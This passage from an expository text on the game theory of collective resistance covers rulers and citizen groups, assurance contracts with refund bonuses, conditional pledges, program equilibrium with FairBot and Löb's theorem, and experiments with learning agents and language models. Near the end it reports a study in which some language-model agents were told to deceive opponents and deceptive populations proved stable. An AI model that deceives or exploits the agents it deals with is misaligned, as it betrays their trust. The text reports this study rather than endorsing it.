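Like the investors' penalty for selling to the raider, these bonds are large enough only if each member expects the others to hold firm. A bond must exceed the full cost of 2 to make resisting a member's best choice whatever she expects the others to do. Bonds must also be larger if nobody can tell an honest failure from a refusal, because an honest member then loses her bond whenever she fails. If members fail 10% of the time, the pact of five would need a bond of at least 1.74 instead of 1.56.

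### A ruler and two groups of citizens

All five members suffered if the resistance failed. A ruler can make resistance harder by robbing some of his subjects and giving others a share. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind. He argued that democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect the limits on their power.

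His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B, who can stop the ruler only if both groups resist. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, built a version with the payoffs below, given in the order ruler, A, B.

| What the ruler does | Neither group resists | Both groups resist |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
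| Robs A and shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs both | 12, 2, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

A group that resists loses 1 whether or not it succeeds, and it gains nothing by resisting alone. The ruler can also rob B and share with A. Robbing a group takes 6 from it but yields only 3, because half is wasted. When the ruler robs A alone, he keeps 2 of the 3 and gives 1 to B.

If the ruler robs both groups, A and B, they are in a stag hunt. Each does better to resist if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the other will. If he robs only A, B gets 9 by doing nothing and at most 8 by resisting, so it does nothing. Knowing this, A doesn't resist either, since resisting alone would reduce its payoff from 2 to 1. If all three play only once and care only about their own payoffs, the ruler therefore always robs at least one group. Leaving both groups alone gives the three players the largest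 total payoff, 22, but is never an equilibrium.

Weingast pointed out that the outcome can change if the game is repeated. Suppose both groups resist every robbery, whichever group is the target, until one of them lets a robbery pass. After that, neither resists, and the ruler robs both in every round. When he robs A, group B can let it pass and get 9 now and 2 in every later round, or resist and get 7 now and 8 in every later round. Resisting therefore gives B 2 less today and 6 more in each later round. B does better by resisting if it values a payoff in the next round at more than a quarter of the same payoff today. The ruler expects both groups to resist, so he robs neither.

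Group B defends A here because it would otherwise lose A's protection. But the repeated game also has bad equilibria, including one in which the ruler robs A in every round and B always accepts its share. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the players end up in. A constitution can help by defining which acts count as robbery, so that each group knows when to resist and can expect the other to do the same. It then serves as a focal point, like Alexander's fence, and doesn't need an outside police force to uphold it.

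Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, developed this idea into a general account of law. They argued that people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a stable, open, clear and general standard of what deserves punishment. They admitted that they couldn't yet explain how to create such an order where none exists. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, observed that constitutions often come out of crises, citing England's Glorious Revolution as one example. The theory is better at explaining how a constitution can hold once people believe in it than how they come to believe in it.

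### Supporters who can depose their leader

In Weingast's model, the ruler would be better off if his subjects couldn't restrain him. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argued that a leader still competing for power can instead gain by giving his supporters the means to bring him down. To get captains to fight for him, he has to promise them a share of the revenue. But after winning he needs them only when a new challenger appears, so he is tempted to stop paying. If the captains foresee this, they won't fight for him.

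In Myerson's model, an absolute leader deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, the others don't find out, so he loses only that captain's support. If the captains meet regularly at a court, a complaint from one reaches all the others, and even an unexplained absence may warn them. They then expect the leader to cheat them too, and they all stop supporting him. Myerson calls the court weak if the leader can stay in power until the next challenger arrives, and strong if he falls at once.

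He gives an example in which an island yields 90 a year and a challenger appears about once every five years. (Years are used here for illustration, since his model doesn't specify a unit of time.) Fighting a battle costs a captain 5. If rivals have 30 captains each, a leader does best to recruit 30 too. The leader must promise each captain 2.5 a year, or 75 in total, which leaves him 15.

By Myerson's formulas, keeping this promise is worth 100 to the leader in discounted future income. Cheating his captains and keeping the whole 90 until the next challenger removes him is worth 360. A weak court therefore can't make his promise credible, so he recruits no captains. With a strong court, he would lose power immediately if he cheated, so cheating is worth nothing to him and the captains can believe him. An absolute leader couldn't recruit anybody once his rivals had more than about 12 captains,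 and for a leader with a weak court the limit is about 16.

This works even if the captains dislike each other. Each wants to support the leader only if enough others do, because a small force usually loses. In the example, even the island's entire revenue couldn't pay for a force of six or fewer. So when the others desert a leader who has cheated one captain, each captain does better to leave too. The Zoroastrians, by contrast, could ignore the ban on the Taoists because it did them no immediate harm.

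Medieval merchants who traded abroad also had to deal with rulers whom no law restrained. Hadfield and Weingast report that Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) studied how coalitions of merchants, of which the merchant guild is the best known, got such rulers to protect their persons and property and enforce their contracts. A ruler who robs one foreign merchant risks losing that merchant's future trade, which may be worth less than the stolen goods. If all the merchants stay away until he makes amends, he can lose far more than he took.

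Merchants in a boycott face a temptation that Myerson's captains don't. A merchant who keeps trading while the others stay away can hope for unusually good prices, and he still gains if the boycott succeeds. The guild therefore needs some hold over its own members. In this respect it is closer to the pact of five, which needs a bond, than to a court that a leader's supporters have every reason to follow.

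### Resistance in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested the game with the ruler and two groups on 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. In each group of three, one student played the leader and the other two played the responders, and they kept these roles throughout. The instructions used neutral labels for all the choices. Some students met new partners in every round. Others stayed in the same group for eight rounds, for all fifty, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of these versions, before deciding, the responders could tell each other whether they meant to resist. These messages weren't binding, and the leader couldn't see them.

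Leaders soon learned to divide the responders. In the first ten rounds, responders resisted together 69% of the time when a leader tried to take from both. After that, more than 95% of the leaders' attacks targeted one responder (the victim) and gave a share to the other (the beneficiary). The table leaves out the first twenty rounds, in which the students were still learning.

| How long groups stayed together | Leader attacked, without messages | Leader attacked, with messages | Joint resistance to divisive attacks, without messages | Joint resistance to divisive attacks, with messages |
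|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die came up 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Even the highest rate of joint resistance was low, but these rates understate its effect. They cover only attacks that took place, not those a leader no longer attempted because the group had resisted earlier ones.

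If beneficiaries cared only about money, none would resist in a single round, and messages would make no difference. Cason and Mui argue that some people dislike what the leader is doing enough to give up money to stop it, provided they expect the victim to resist too. Messages help these people find each other. When both responders said they would resist, they did so together 48% to 70% of the time, depending on the version. When only the victim said so, they resisted together just 1% to 4% of the time. The beneficiary learns little from the victim's willingness, because the victim has an obvious reason to want help.

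Weingast argues that repetition gives a beneficiary a reason to help the victim. Cason and Mui noticed that it also lets the leader take revenge. Among eight-round games in which the leader attacked in at least six rounds, there were 22 in which the beneficiary had resisted in the first round. In 18 of those 22, the leader then made that beneficiary the next victim. Without messages, repetition clearly reduced attacks only when groups stayed together for all fifty rounds. The reduction was weaker in eight-round games and not statistically significant when a die decided how long the group lasted.

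Another version supports the view that fear of revenge kept beneficiaries from resisting. Groups again played eight rounds together without messages, but the computer shuffled the responders' labels every round, so the leader couldn't tell who had resisted him. Beneficiaries then resisted 30.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% when labels were fixed. Joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, more than messages achieved in the other eight-round games. Hiding who did what kept the outsider from treating members differently, as the secret ballot does in Dal Bó's bribery model.

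Beneficiaries who risked resisting often helped. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader attacked at least once but left both responders alone for at least half the rounds, including the last. A beneficiary had resisted in 26 of these games. Among sessions in which groups stayed together for fifty rounds and could send messages, the rate of joint resistance ranged from zero to 89%. Such variation would be expected in a game with several equilibria, where a group's early experience can settle what its members expect of each other.

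Cason and Mui report that a 2010 experiment by Rigdon and Smith also confirmed that communication reduces attacks when the game is played only once. The evidence that communication helps is therefore fairly consistent, at least when the leader can't listen in. Cason and Mui suggest that this gives rulers a reason to make their subjects' conversations visible, and even to discourage nonpolitical clubs and cafés, where people learn whom they can trust. The experiments can't show how much people would risk against a real ruler, since a student who resisted and failed lost only a little money.

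### When some members have less to lose

A pact is easier to hold together when all its members have about as much to lose. Weingast's argument assumes that B will suffer as badly as A if their cooperation breaks down. Suppose instead that the ruler would go on robbing one group at a time, and that B would be the victim in only a fraction *r* of the rounds. B would get 2 in those rounds and 9 in the rest, or 9 − 7*r* on average, compared with 8 if the ruler left everyone alone. If *r* is below one seventh, B is better off without the pact and has no selfish reason to defend A, however much it cares about the future.

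One reply is that a pact can cover several rules at once. In *The logic of commitment*, a chapter on how societies sustain the rule of law, Gowder points out that groups often care intensely about different rules. Each can help defend a rule it mildly dislikes in return for help with the one that matters most to it. A group that would never need protection from robbery might still need protection for its religion. This makes the pact as a whole worth keeping, although it obliges members to uphold some rules they would rather be rid of.

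Members with a lot to lose could also pay the others to take part. In the illustration with five members, a member who valued success at only 1 would never bear the full cost of 2, even if the outcome depended on her. The others would be willing to make up the difference if they couldn't succeed without her. The experiments also suggest that a minority of beneficiaries will resist for no material reward, but a group can't count on having enough of them.

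Gowder argues that a legal order survives if it serves those whose help is needed to enforce it against the powerful, but this does not guarantee that it will serve anyone else. Male citizens in ancient Athens had the wealth and arms to hold officials to the law, so the law protected even the poorest of them. It did not give equal rights to women, slaves or resident foreigners, whose help the citizens did not need. Members may also abandon a pact if they come to fear something else more than the threat it was meant to counter. Gowder thinks this happened in Athens during the war with Sparta, when fear of an oligarchic conspiracy led people to disregard the law.

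Gowder nevertheless expects broader pacts to last longer on the whole. A coalition that contains all the members of another, and is no harder to organise, can resist whenever the smaller one can and in some other situations too. Larger groups are usually harder to organise, but he thinks that shared laws and mutual trust reduce the difference. Adding people needn't dilute the benefit, since a person's protection from arbitrary beatings is worth no less when her neighbour has it too. He presents these as bold claims that go beyond his evidence and that others should test.

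A growing threat can also bring people into a pact that used to ignore them. Gowder imagines a king whose nobles are strong enough to hold him to the law alone, so neither he nor they take much notice of the townspeople. Then the king centralises his army, and the nobles can no longer resist him without help. They may win the townspeople over by offering them the protection of the law, or the king may become a dictator.

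The numbers in the five-member illustration change similarly if the threat grows and four members have to resist instead of three. A pact of three is then useless. With a failure rate of 0.1, a pact of five succeeds 92% of the time, and each member's resistance adds 26 percentage points to that chance. Resisting is worth 2.62 to her and costs her 2, so the full pact holds without the bond it needed against the weaker threat.

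## Pledges that bind only if others are bound

A member who resists a common threat when too few others do bears the burden of resisting without stopping the threat. She can avoid that risk with a conditional commitment, such as "I will resist if at least three of us have pledged to." If too few members pledge, nobody has to resist.

In the five-member example, resisting lowers a member's payoff by 2. Success requires at least three resisters and raises the payoff of all five members by 10 each. We assume for now that no effort fails, that signers keep their word, and that nobody resists unless enough members have signed. The table shows one member's payoff when the pledge requires three signatures and when it requires five, with her own counting toward the total.

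| Other members who sign | Threshold of three: she signs | Threshold of three: she refuses | Threshold of five: she signs | Threshold of five: she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Her payoff never falls below zero, because she resists only when resistance succeeds. But a threshold of three allows free riders, people who benefit from a result without helping to achieve it. If three or four others sign, she gets 10 by refusing and only 8 by signing. So at best exactly three of the five members sign, and if three refuse in the hope of free riding, the pledge lapses.

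A threshold of five removes this temptation. A member who refuses gets nothing, whatever the others do, so she can only gain by signing. But this threshold also gives every member a veto. The pact can fail because one member is away, misunderstands it, values success at less than 2, or holds out in the hope that the others will pay her to sign. If each member signs with probability 0.95, independently of the others, at least three sign 99.9% of the time, but all five sign only 77% of the time.

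The higher threshold also means that five people work when three would be enough, which cuts the group's total gain from 44 to 40. The extra effort is useful if efforts sometimes fail. With the earlier failure rate of 0.1, each member of the full pact gets 7.91 if everyone signs and nothing if she refuses, so she signs. Once the others are bound, though, she still gains by staying at home, so the group still needs a bond to make her keep her word.

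### Refunds and bonuses

Economists call protection from a common threat a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. A dike, for example, protects everyone nearby, and the neighbours can't easily exclude somebody who paid nothing, as the economist Alexander Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026). He credits Paul Samuelson with stating the problem in its modern form in 1954. Samuelson was pessimistic because each person does better by understating what the good is worth to him.

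In an assurance contract, people pledge contributions, and the organiser builds the dike if the pledges cover its cost and returns the money if they don't. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, modelled a version in which everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else and may offer any amount. They proved that the equilibria passing two tests lead to exactly the outcomes in the core, meaning those that no subgroup could improve on with its own resources. One test excludes a choice if another choice is never worse and sometimes better. The other requires an equilibrium to survive a small chance that people make mistakes.

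The unanimous pledge shows why such tests matter. Nobody signing is an equilibrium, since a single signature changes nothing. But refusing is never better than signing and is sometimes worse, so the first test rules this equilibrium out. People may still refuse if they are sure the pledge will fail and signing takes any effort. In the abstract of *Better Crowdfunding*, listed on *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*, Tabarrok and his co-authors attribute the failure of most crowdfunding campaigns to this kind of coordination problem.

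Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed a remedy: the entrepreneur pays the signers a bonus if the threshold is missed. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives his example of a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people, who are each asked for $80. With a $5 bonus, the tenth person gains $20 by pledging if the other nine all pledge, and $5 if any of them refuses. He gets nothing in either case if he refuses, so pledging is dominant. All ten therefore pledge, and the entrepreneur never pays a bonus. The developer who promised $10,000 for a decisive vote used the same method against her neighbours, changing their choices by offering money she expected to keep.

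In this example, requiring all ten pledges deters free riders. The bonus can instead overcome distrust. Suppose an outsider promises each signer among the five members a bonus of 1 if fewer than three sign. A member who expects nobody else to sign now gets 1 for signing instead of 0, so everyone refusing is no longer an equilibrium. But if three others have signed, she still gets 10 by refusing and 8 by signing, so the group has to require every signature to prevent free riding.

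Requiring every signature is risky for the entrepreneur who promises the bonus. With ten people, a single refusal would cost him $45. He can ask everyone for $80 only if he is confident that they all value the good at more than that. The post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, on the forum LessWrong, makes this the main objection to the idea. Tabarrok had claimed that under certain assumptions the entrepreneur's profit grows in proportion to the number of customers. The post derives a profit that grows only with the square root of that number, so four times as many customers would bring in twice the profit. A likely reason is that an entrepreneur who is unsure of his customers must set the threshold below full participation. Each customer then pays for the chance that his pledge decides whether the threshold is met, and in a crowd of *n* people that chance is at best roughly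 proportional to 1/√*n*.

Laboratory evidence is favourable so far. Tabarrok reports on Cato Unbound that an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas (2017) found that refund bonuses increased the provision of public goods, and on Marginal Revolution that further experiments with the same two economists also worked. He invented the mechanism and took part in some of these tests, so they aren't independent confirmation. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of one of his talks, adds that bonuses did best when only early contributors could earn them. It also reports that organisers had to pay the bonus about 33% of the time, which the theory doesn't predict, so an entrepreneur would need to budget for bonuses.

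### Letting each member choose a number

The pledges described so far set one threshold for everybody. The economist Andreas Reischmann designed a mechanism in which members choose their own. Each of five people sends a number from 0 to 5, and a person who sends 3 offers to contribute if at least three others do. Sending 0 means contributing in any case, and sending 5 means never contributing, since there are only four others. The largest group whose members' conditions are all satisfied then contributes. If three people send 2, one sends 4 and one sends 5, the first three contribute. If three people send 3 and the other two send 5, nobody contributes.

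*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested conditional pledges in a game where each player starts a round with 10 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a project. Each contribution pays each of the five players 6 points, so a contributor loses 4 points on her own contribution and gives the other four a total of 24.

| Players who contribute | Points for each contributor | Points for each of the others |
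|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 |
| 4 | 24 | 34 |
| 5 | 30 | – |

Without conditions, each person does best by keeping their points, whatever the others do. With conditions, any number of contributors except one can be an equilibrium. Suppose that in a group of five, three people pledge to contribute if at least two others do, and the remaining two require five others, which is impossible. If any of the three withdraws, the project collapses, and neither of the remaining two gains by joining alone. Reischmann admits that this prediction isn't much use, because it rules out only the case of a single contributor.

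He expected groups to do better than this over time because members can raise their offers without risk. Suppose three people are contributing. Each of the other two has 28 points and can switch from "never" to "only if all four others contribute". A player who makes this offer contributes only if all five do, which gives her 30. Once both have switched, all five contribute. Reischmann calls such an offer unexploitable, because it can't leave the person who makes it contributing and worse off than she is now. If people move only to unexploitable offers that don't immediately hurt them, the group can only settle where four or five contribute. It may stop at four, because the last player gets 34 by staying out and would get only 30 by joining.

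The experiment used 195 people, mostly students, at Heidelberg University. They stayed in the same groups of five for twenty rounds and earned €11.55 on average. Fifteen groups knew that everyone benefited equally from the project. In the other 24 groups, each player had a 20% chance of being someone who got nothing from it, and players knew only their own situation. Some groups used the conditional mechanism, and others simply chose whether to contribute. The table shows contribution rates in the last ten rounds. (For the groups with private information, it covers only players who benefited from the project.)

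| What players knew | Conditional offers | Plain voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's benefit | 93% | 60% |
| Only their own benefit | 81% | 53% |

When everybody knew the benefits, groups with and without conditional offers started at similar levels of contribution, but contributions then fell in the groups without them, as they usually do in such experiments. In the last four rounds, every group with conditional offers and full information had four or five contributors. With private information, about a quarter of outcomes fell short of the efficient level, and cooperation dropped sharply at the end. Some players tried to free ride on a group whose members had all made their offers conditional on one another, and the project collapsed, because a demanding threshold lets one careless player veto it for everyone.

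The theory predicted groups' final outcomes better than the steps they took to reach them. Of the twenty groups with conditional offers, fourteen had settled on one outcome by the end, and all fourteen outcomes were efficient. But only about half the players' messages were the safe improvements that the theory assumes. The published article, *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), reports the same advantage over plain contributions.

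*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) tested a broader version, with more mixed results. Players could contribute different amounts and send two offers of the form "I will give *x* if the total reaches *y*". When they knew each other's benefits, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient and contributions were higher than without conditions. When they didn't, plain voluntary contributions did equally well, to the experimenters' surprise. Conditional offers therefore seem most dependable when the choice is simple and members know what the others would gain. In all these experiments a computer carried out the offers, so nobody could break one.

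### The problem of circular pledges

Conditional pledges refer to each other, so they may not determine a single outcome. Bastianello and Ismail give the example of two people planning a holiday. If one will go exactly when the other goes, and the other will go exactly when the first stays at home, no combination of choices satisfies both rules. If each will go exactly when the other does, both going and both staying satisfy the rules, so the rules don't determine which happens.

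Reischmann's mechanism avoids both problems. Each offer becomes easier to satisfy as more people contribute, so there is always a single largest group whose members' conditions are all met, and the mechanism selects that group. This works only because nobody may make an offer like "I will contribute if you don't". Someone must also collect the offers and apply the rule.

The regress is worse when pledges depend on other people's pledges rather than on their actions. Suppose two soldiers in the mountain pass will each stay only if the other is committed to staying. Each commitment then depends on the other, so neither soldier can finish checking his companion's commitment before making his own.

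### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed treating such commitments as computer programs. Each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own.

One short program can sustain cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. For the soldiers, it would read: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, stay. Otherwise, flee." If both submit it, both stay and get 2. If one soldier submits anything else, the other soldier's program makes the other soldier flee, and the first gets at most 1. The program avoids the circularity because it compares the two texts instead of working out what the other program would do.

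This exact matching also makes the program brittle. An extra space or a differently named variable is enough for it to reject a program that would have behaved identically. Five members of a pact would all have to submit exactly the same text, and one slip would stop all of them from cooperating. It would help if a program could check what another does instead of how it is written, but Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that, by a result in logic called Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide how an arbitrary program will behave. Running the other program doesn't work either, because two programs that both try this will wait for each other forever.

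Barasz, Christiano and co-authors proposed a less brittle solution in 2014, in a paper on cooperation through provability logic. Their program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Two FairBots may seem stuck, since each needs a proof about a program that is itself waiting for a proof. As Lin and colleagues explain, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this. It concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. In symbols, where □*P* means that *P* is provable:

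□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, making *P* true. This argument can be formalized in the proof system, so the system can prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove *P*. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate. The two programs don't need identical source code, so different programmers can write them. A FairBot facing a program that always defects finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

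The argument extends to larger groups. Suppose each of the five members submits a program that resists if it can prove that at least two others will. If there were a proof that all five resist, each program would find it and resist, so by the same reasoning the proof exists and all five do resist. But this isn't an equilibrium, because a member who switches to a program that never resists gets 10 instead of 8. The other four programs can still prove enough about each other to go on resisting. To prevent this, each program must require proof that all four others will resist. Better logic makes the pledges consistent, but the group must still choose between allowing free riders and giving every member a veto.

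FairBot also needs enough time to find the proof. A real program must stop searching at some point, and if it has not found a proof by then, it will defect even against a partner that would cooperate. Members also need some assurance that the program they read is the one that will run.

### The commitment folk theorem

Programs are one way to make one commitment depend on another. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) treats such commitments more generally. Each player picks a commitment device, which specifies what its owner will do for each device the other player might pick. The owner's action depends on the other player's choice of device, not on his eventual action, so any pair of devices determines what both players do without circularity.

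Game theorists call a result a folk theorem if it shows that almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium. The name comes from a result about repeated games that they knew long before anyone published it. The commitment version applies to a game that two players play once. An outcome can be an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that the players can produce it by some combination of actions, or by a lottery over several combinations.
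- It is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least as much as he could guarantee himself whatever the other did.

The theorem also assumes that the devices respond to the players' actual choices and that nobody can override their own device afterwards. Committing is voluntary, since each player may decline and play the original game. Zhu and colleagues object that players have to reveal their commitments to each other, which may be impractical.

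The theorem holds because two players can sustain any outcome that meets its conditions by choosing matching devices. Each device plays its owner's part in the outcome if the other player has chosen the matching device. Otherwise, it takes whatever action holds the other player down to the amount he could guarantee himself. Since the outcome gives each player at least that much, neither gains by switching devices. The copy-checking program is an example, with fleeing as the punishment.

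The threshold of five works the same way for a larger group. If one member refuses to sign, the other four let the threat succeed, which leaves her with zero. But each of the four also loses the 8 they would have gained. In a two-player game, the punishment falls on the player who caused it and perhaps on the punisher, but with five players it also falls on three members who did nothing wrong and may have trusted the wrong person.

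More players also make the conditions harder to state. Punishers can sometimes hold a player to a lower payoff by coordinating than by acting separately, so the payoff he can guarantee himself depends on what the devices allow the others to do together. For their own version of conditional rules, Bastianello and Ismail proved that every three-player game has a Pareto optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Their proof builds this equilibrium around an outcome that gives one player his highest possible payoff in the game but may be poor for the other two.

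### Many equilibria, including bad ones

The folk theorem shows that conditional commitments can support cooperation, but not that they will. The outcome in which both soldiers flee meets its conditions, as does the one in which both stay. The devices can even sustain exploitation. Suppose the soldiers agree on a lottery in which both stay with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 the first flees and leaves the second to die at his mortar. The first soldier then gets 2.4 on average and the second 1.2. If the first soldier's device allows no other agreement, the second would get only 1 by refusing, so he does better to agree.

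The five members' commitment devices can also support many outcomes, including resistance by all five, by any three, or by none. A pact in which the same three members always resist is as stable as one in which the members take turns. When members disagree about which outcome to choose, their commitments can conflict.

FairBot cooperates rather than defects when it meets another FairBot, and Reischmann's rule always picks the largest group that the offers allow. Both results come from the design of the program or mechanism. A group that uses one has already agreed to prefer more cooperation to less, which is easy to agree on when more cooperation is better for everyone but harder when members want different kinds of agreement.

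### Learning to commit

Recent work with artificial agents gives some idea of whether players who start without such a rule can find the good outcomes. Zhu and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. In each round, every agent announced a proposed action, saw the others' proposals, and then decided whether to commit. This was a pledge with a threshold of all the agents, so the environment enforced the proposals only if every agent committed, and otherwise they all chose freely.

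In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could make commitments learned to propose cooperation, commit when the other agent proposed it too, and defect when there was no agreement. Agents that learned independently ended in mutual defection, as did agents that could offer each other payments under a contract. In a second game, two agents on a line of squares could each gain by advancing towards the other's starting point, but doing so harmed the other by twice as much. Only the agents that could make commitments learned to stay back.

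A third game was harder because no agreement about a single round could benefit both agents. If one agent took the worse option, it lost 1 point and the other gained 2. Any other combination gave both nothing. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several steps at once, the agents learned to take turns, and each earned an average of half a point per step. The benefit of a commitment can therefore depend on its length as well as its conditions.

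Zhu and colleagues also tried a public-goods game with 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents. The agents accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time in every group size, so vetoes rarely blocked it. But the training procedure helped, because it penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting without an agreement. Zhu and colleagues added this penalty, which they used in the tests of larger groups, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium under these rules. The results are therefore weaker evidence that self-interest alone would lead agents to cooperate than that learning agents can use conditional commitments when something steers them towards proposals that benefit everyone.

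### Language models that read programs

Program equilibrium was almost entirely theoretical until language models could read and write code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well twelve models understood other players' programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness. Unlike the copy-checking program, then, a language model can often recognise a cooperative partner whose code looks unfamiliar.

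In the second experiment, Kimi K2 agents wrote programs to play against each other for ten rounds. Each agent then read its opponent's program and wrote a new one, ten times in all. The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third kind could deceive where it helped.

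All three kinds generally earned most against the cooperative agents. The other two kinds exploited the cooperators, but only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't clearly outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which successful kinds become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from any starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. As the folk theorem would suggest, transparency allowed cooperation but didn't guarantee it.

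It isn't clear how much of this cooperation came from reading code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple programs that responded to the opponent's earlier moves, such as variants of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Such strategies can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if players can't see each other's programs. In an earlier experiment by Hutter (2020), which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite, transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not converge to cooperation. A game played only once would be a cleaner test, because a program could respond only to its opponent's code.

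Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested only two-player games, and in a larger group each player would have more programs to read correctly. Suppose a member of a five-member pact reads each of the other programs correctly 88% of the time and her errors are independent. She would then read all four correctly only 60% of the time. With a threshold of five, one misreading could make her withdraw and end the pact.

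## Who is in the pact and who pays for it

Conditional pledges can make many different agreements stable, but they don't determine who will be in one. If some parties would do better without the rest, the power to make binding promises may only help them exclude the others.

### Three people and $90

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are dividing $90 by majority vote. They could take $30 each, but Ann and Ben can outvote Carl and take $45 each. Carl then gets nothing, so he can offer Ben $50 to change sides and still keep $40. Now Ann gets nothing, so she offers Carl $45, which leaves Ben with nothing. In *The strategy of conflict and cooperation*, Ismail (2018) traces the problem to the mathematician John von Neumann, who noticed in 1928 that any two players in a three-person game might gain by joining forces.

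Any two of Ann, Ben and Carl can vote themselves the whole $90, so a division would be safe only if every pair already had at least $90 between them. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least $270. Each person belongs to two pairs, so this counts everyone twice, and the three of them would need at least $135. They have only $90, so no division is safe from every pair, and the core is empty. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli point out in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (2005) that the same is true whenever a group divides a fixed amount by majority vote, because for any proposal, some majority would object.

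Carl would be safer if the other two needed him. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives an example in which three players can get 1 together and any two of them can get 3/4. The third player adds something, but the core is still empty, because satisfying every pair would take 9/8. In an example from *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (2026), three players can get 3 and any two can get 2, and the only safe division gives them 1 each. When the players are interchangeable and two of them can secure more than two thirds of what all three can, some pair would gain by dropping the third, whatever the division. In a pact against a threat that only all three can stop, a pair can secure well under two thirds, so a safe division exists.

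Ben might hesitate to join Ann if he foresees that Carl will win her over next. If all three are equally likely to be left out in the end, each can expect two thirds of $45, or $30, which the equal split would have given them for certain. Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, a well-known test of stability, doesn't account for this risk. It excludes breakaway groups whose own members would break away again, but it doesn't cover the possibility of a member making a deal with somebody outside the group. Ismail notes that the economists Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston admitted this limitation when they proposed the test in 1987.

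Bonds can stop the bargaining, but they can protect an unequal division as well as an equal one. Suppose all three agree to take $30 each, and anyone who votes for something else forfeits a bond. Any two could gain only $30 between them by cutting out the third, so a bond of just over $15 each is enough. If Ann and Ben instead agree to take $45 each, Carl would offer either of them almost the whole $90 to change sides, so they need bonds of about $45 each. The three-way agreement needs smaller bonds because anyone who might join a plot against it has a share to lose. But Carl gets nothing if Ann and Ben can afford the larger bonds and sign first.

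When nobody has signed anything, the result depends on the procedure. Fréchette and colleagues compared two procedures for five people who need three votes to divide a sum of money. In the first, the group votes on a proposal from a randomly chosen member, repeating this if the proposal fails. Each member can expect a fifth of the money by waiting, so in theory the proposer gives a fifth to each of two others and keeps three fifths. In the second, members announce in turn how much they want until three have compatible demands, and in theory the first three take a third each. The other two get nothing under either procedure. In the researchers' laboratory experiments, the advantage of going first differed much less between the procedures than the theory predicts.

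### Five pirates and 100 coins

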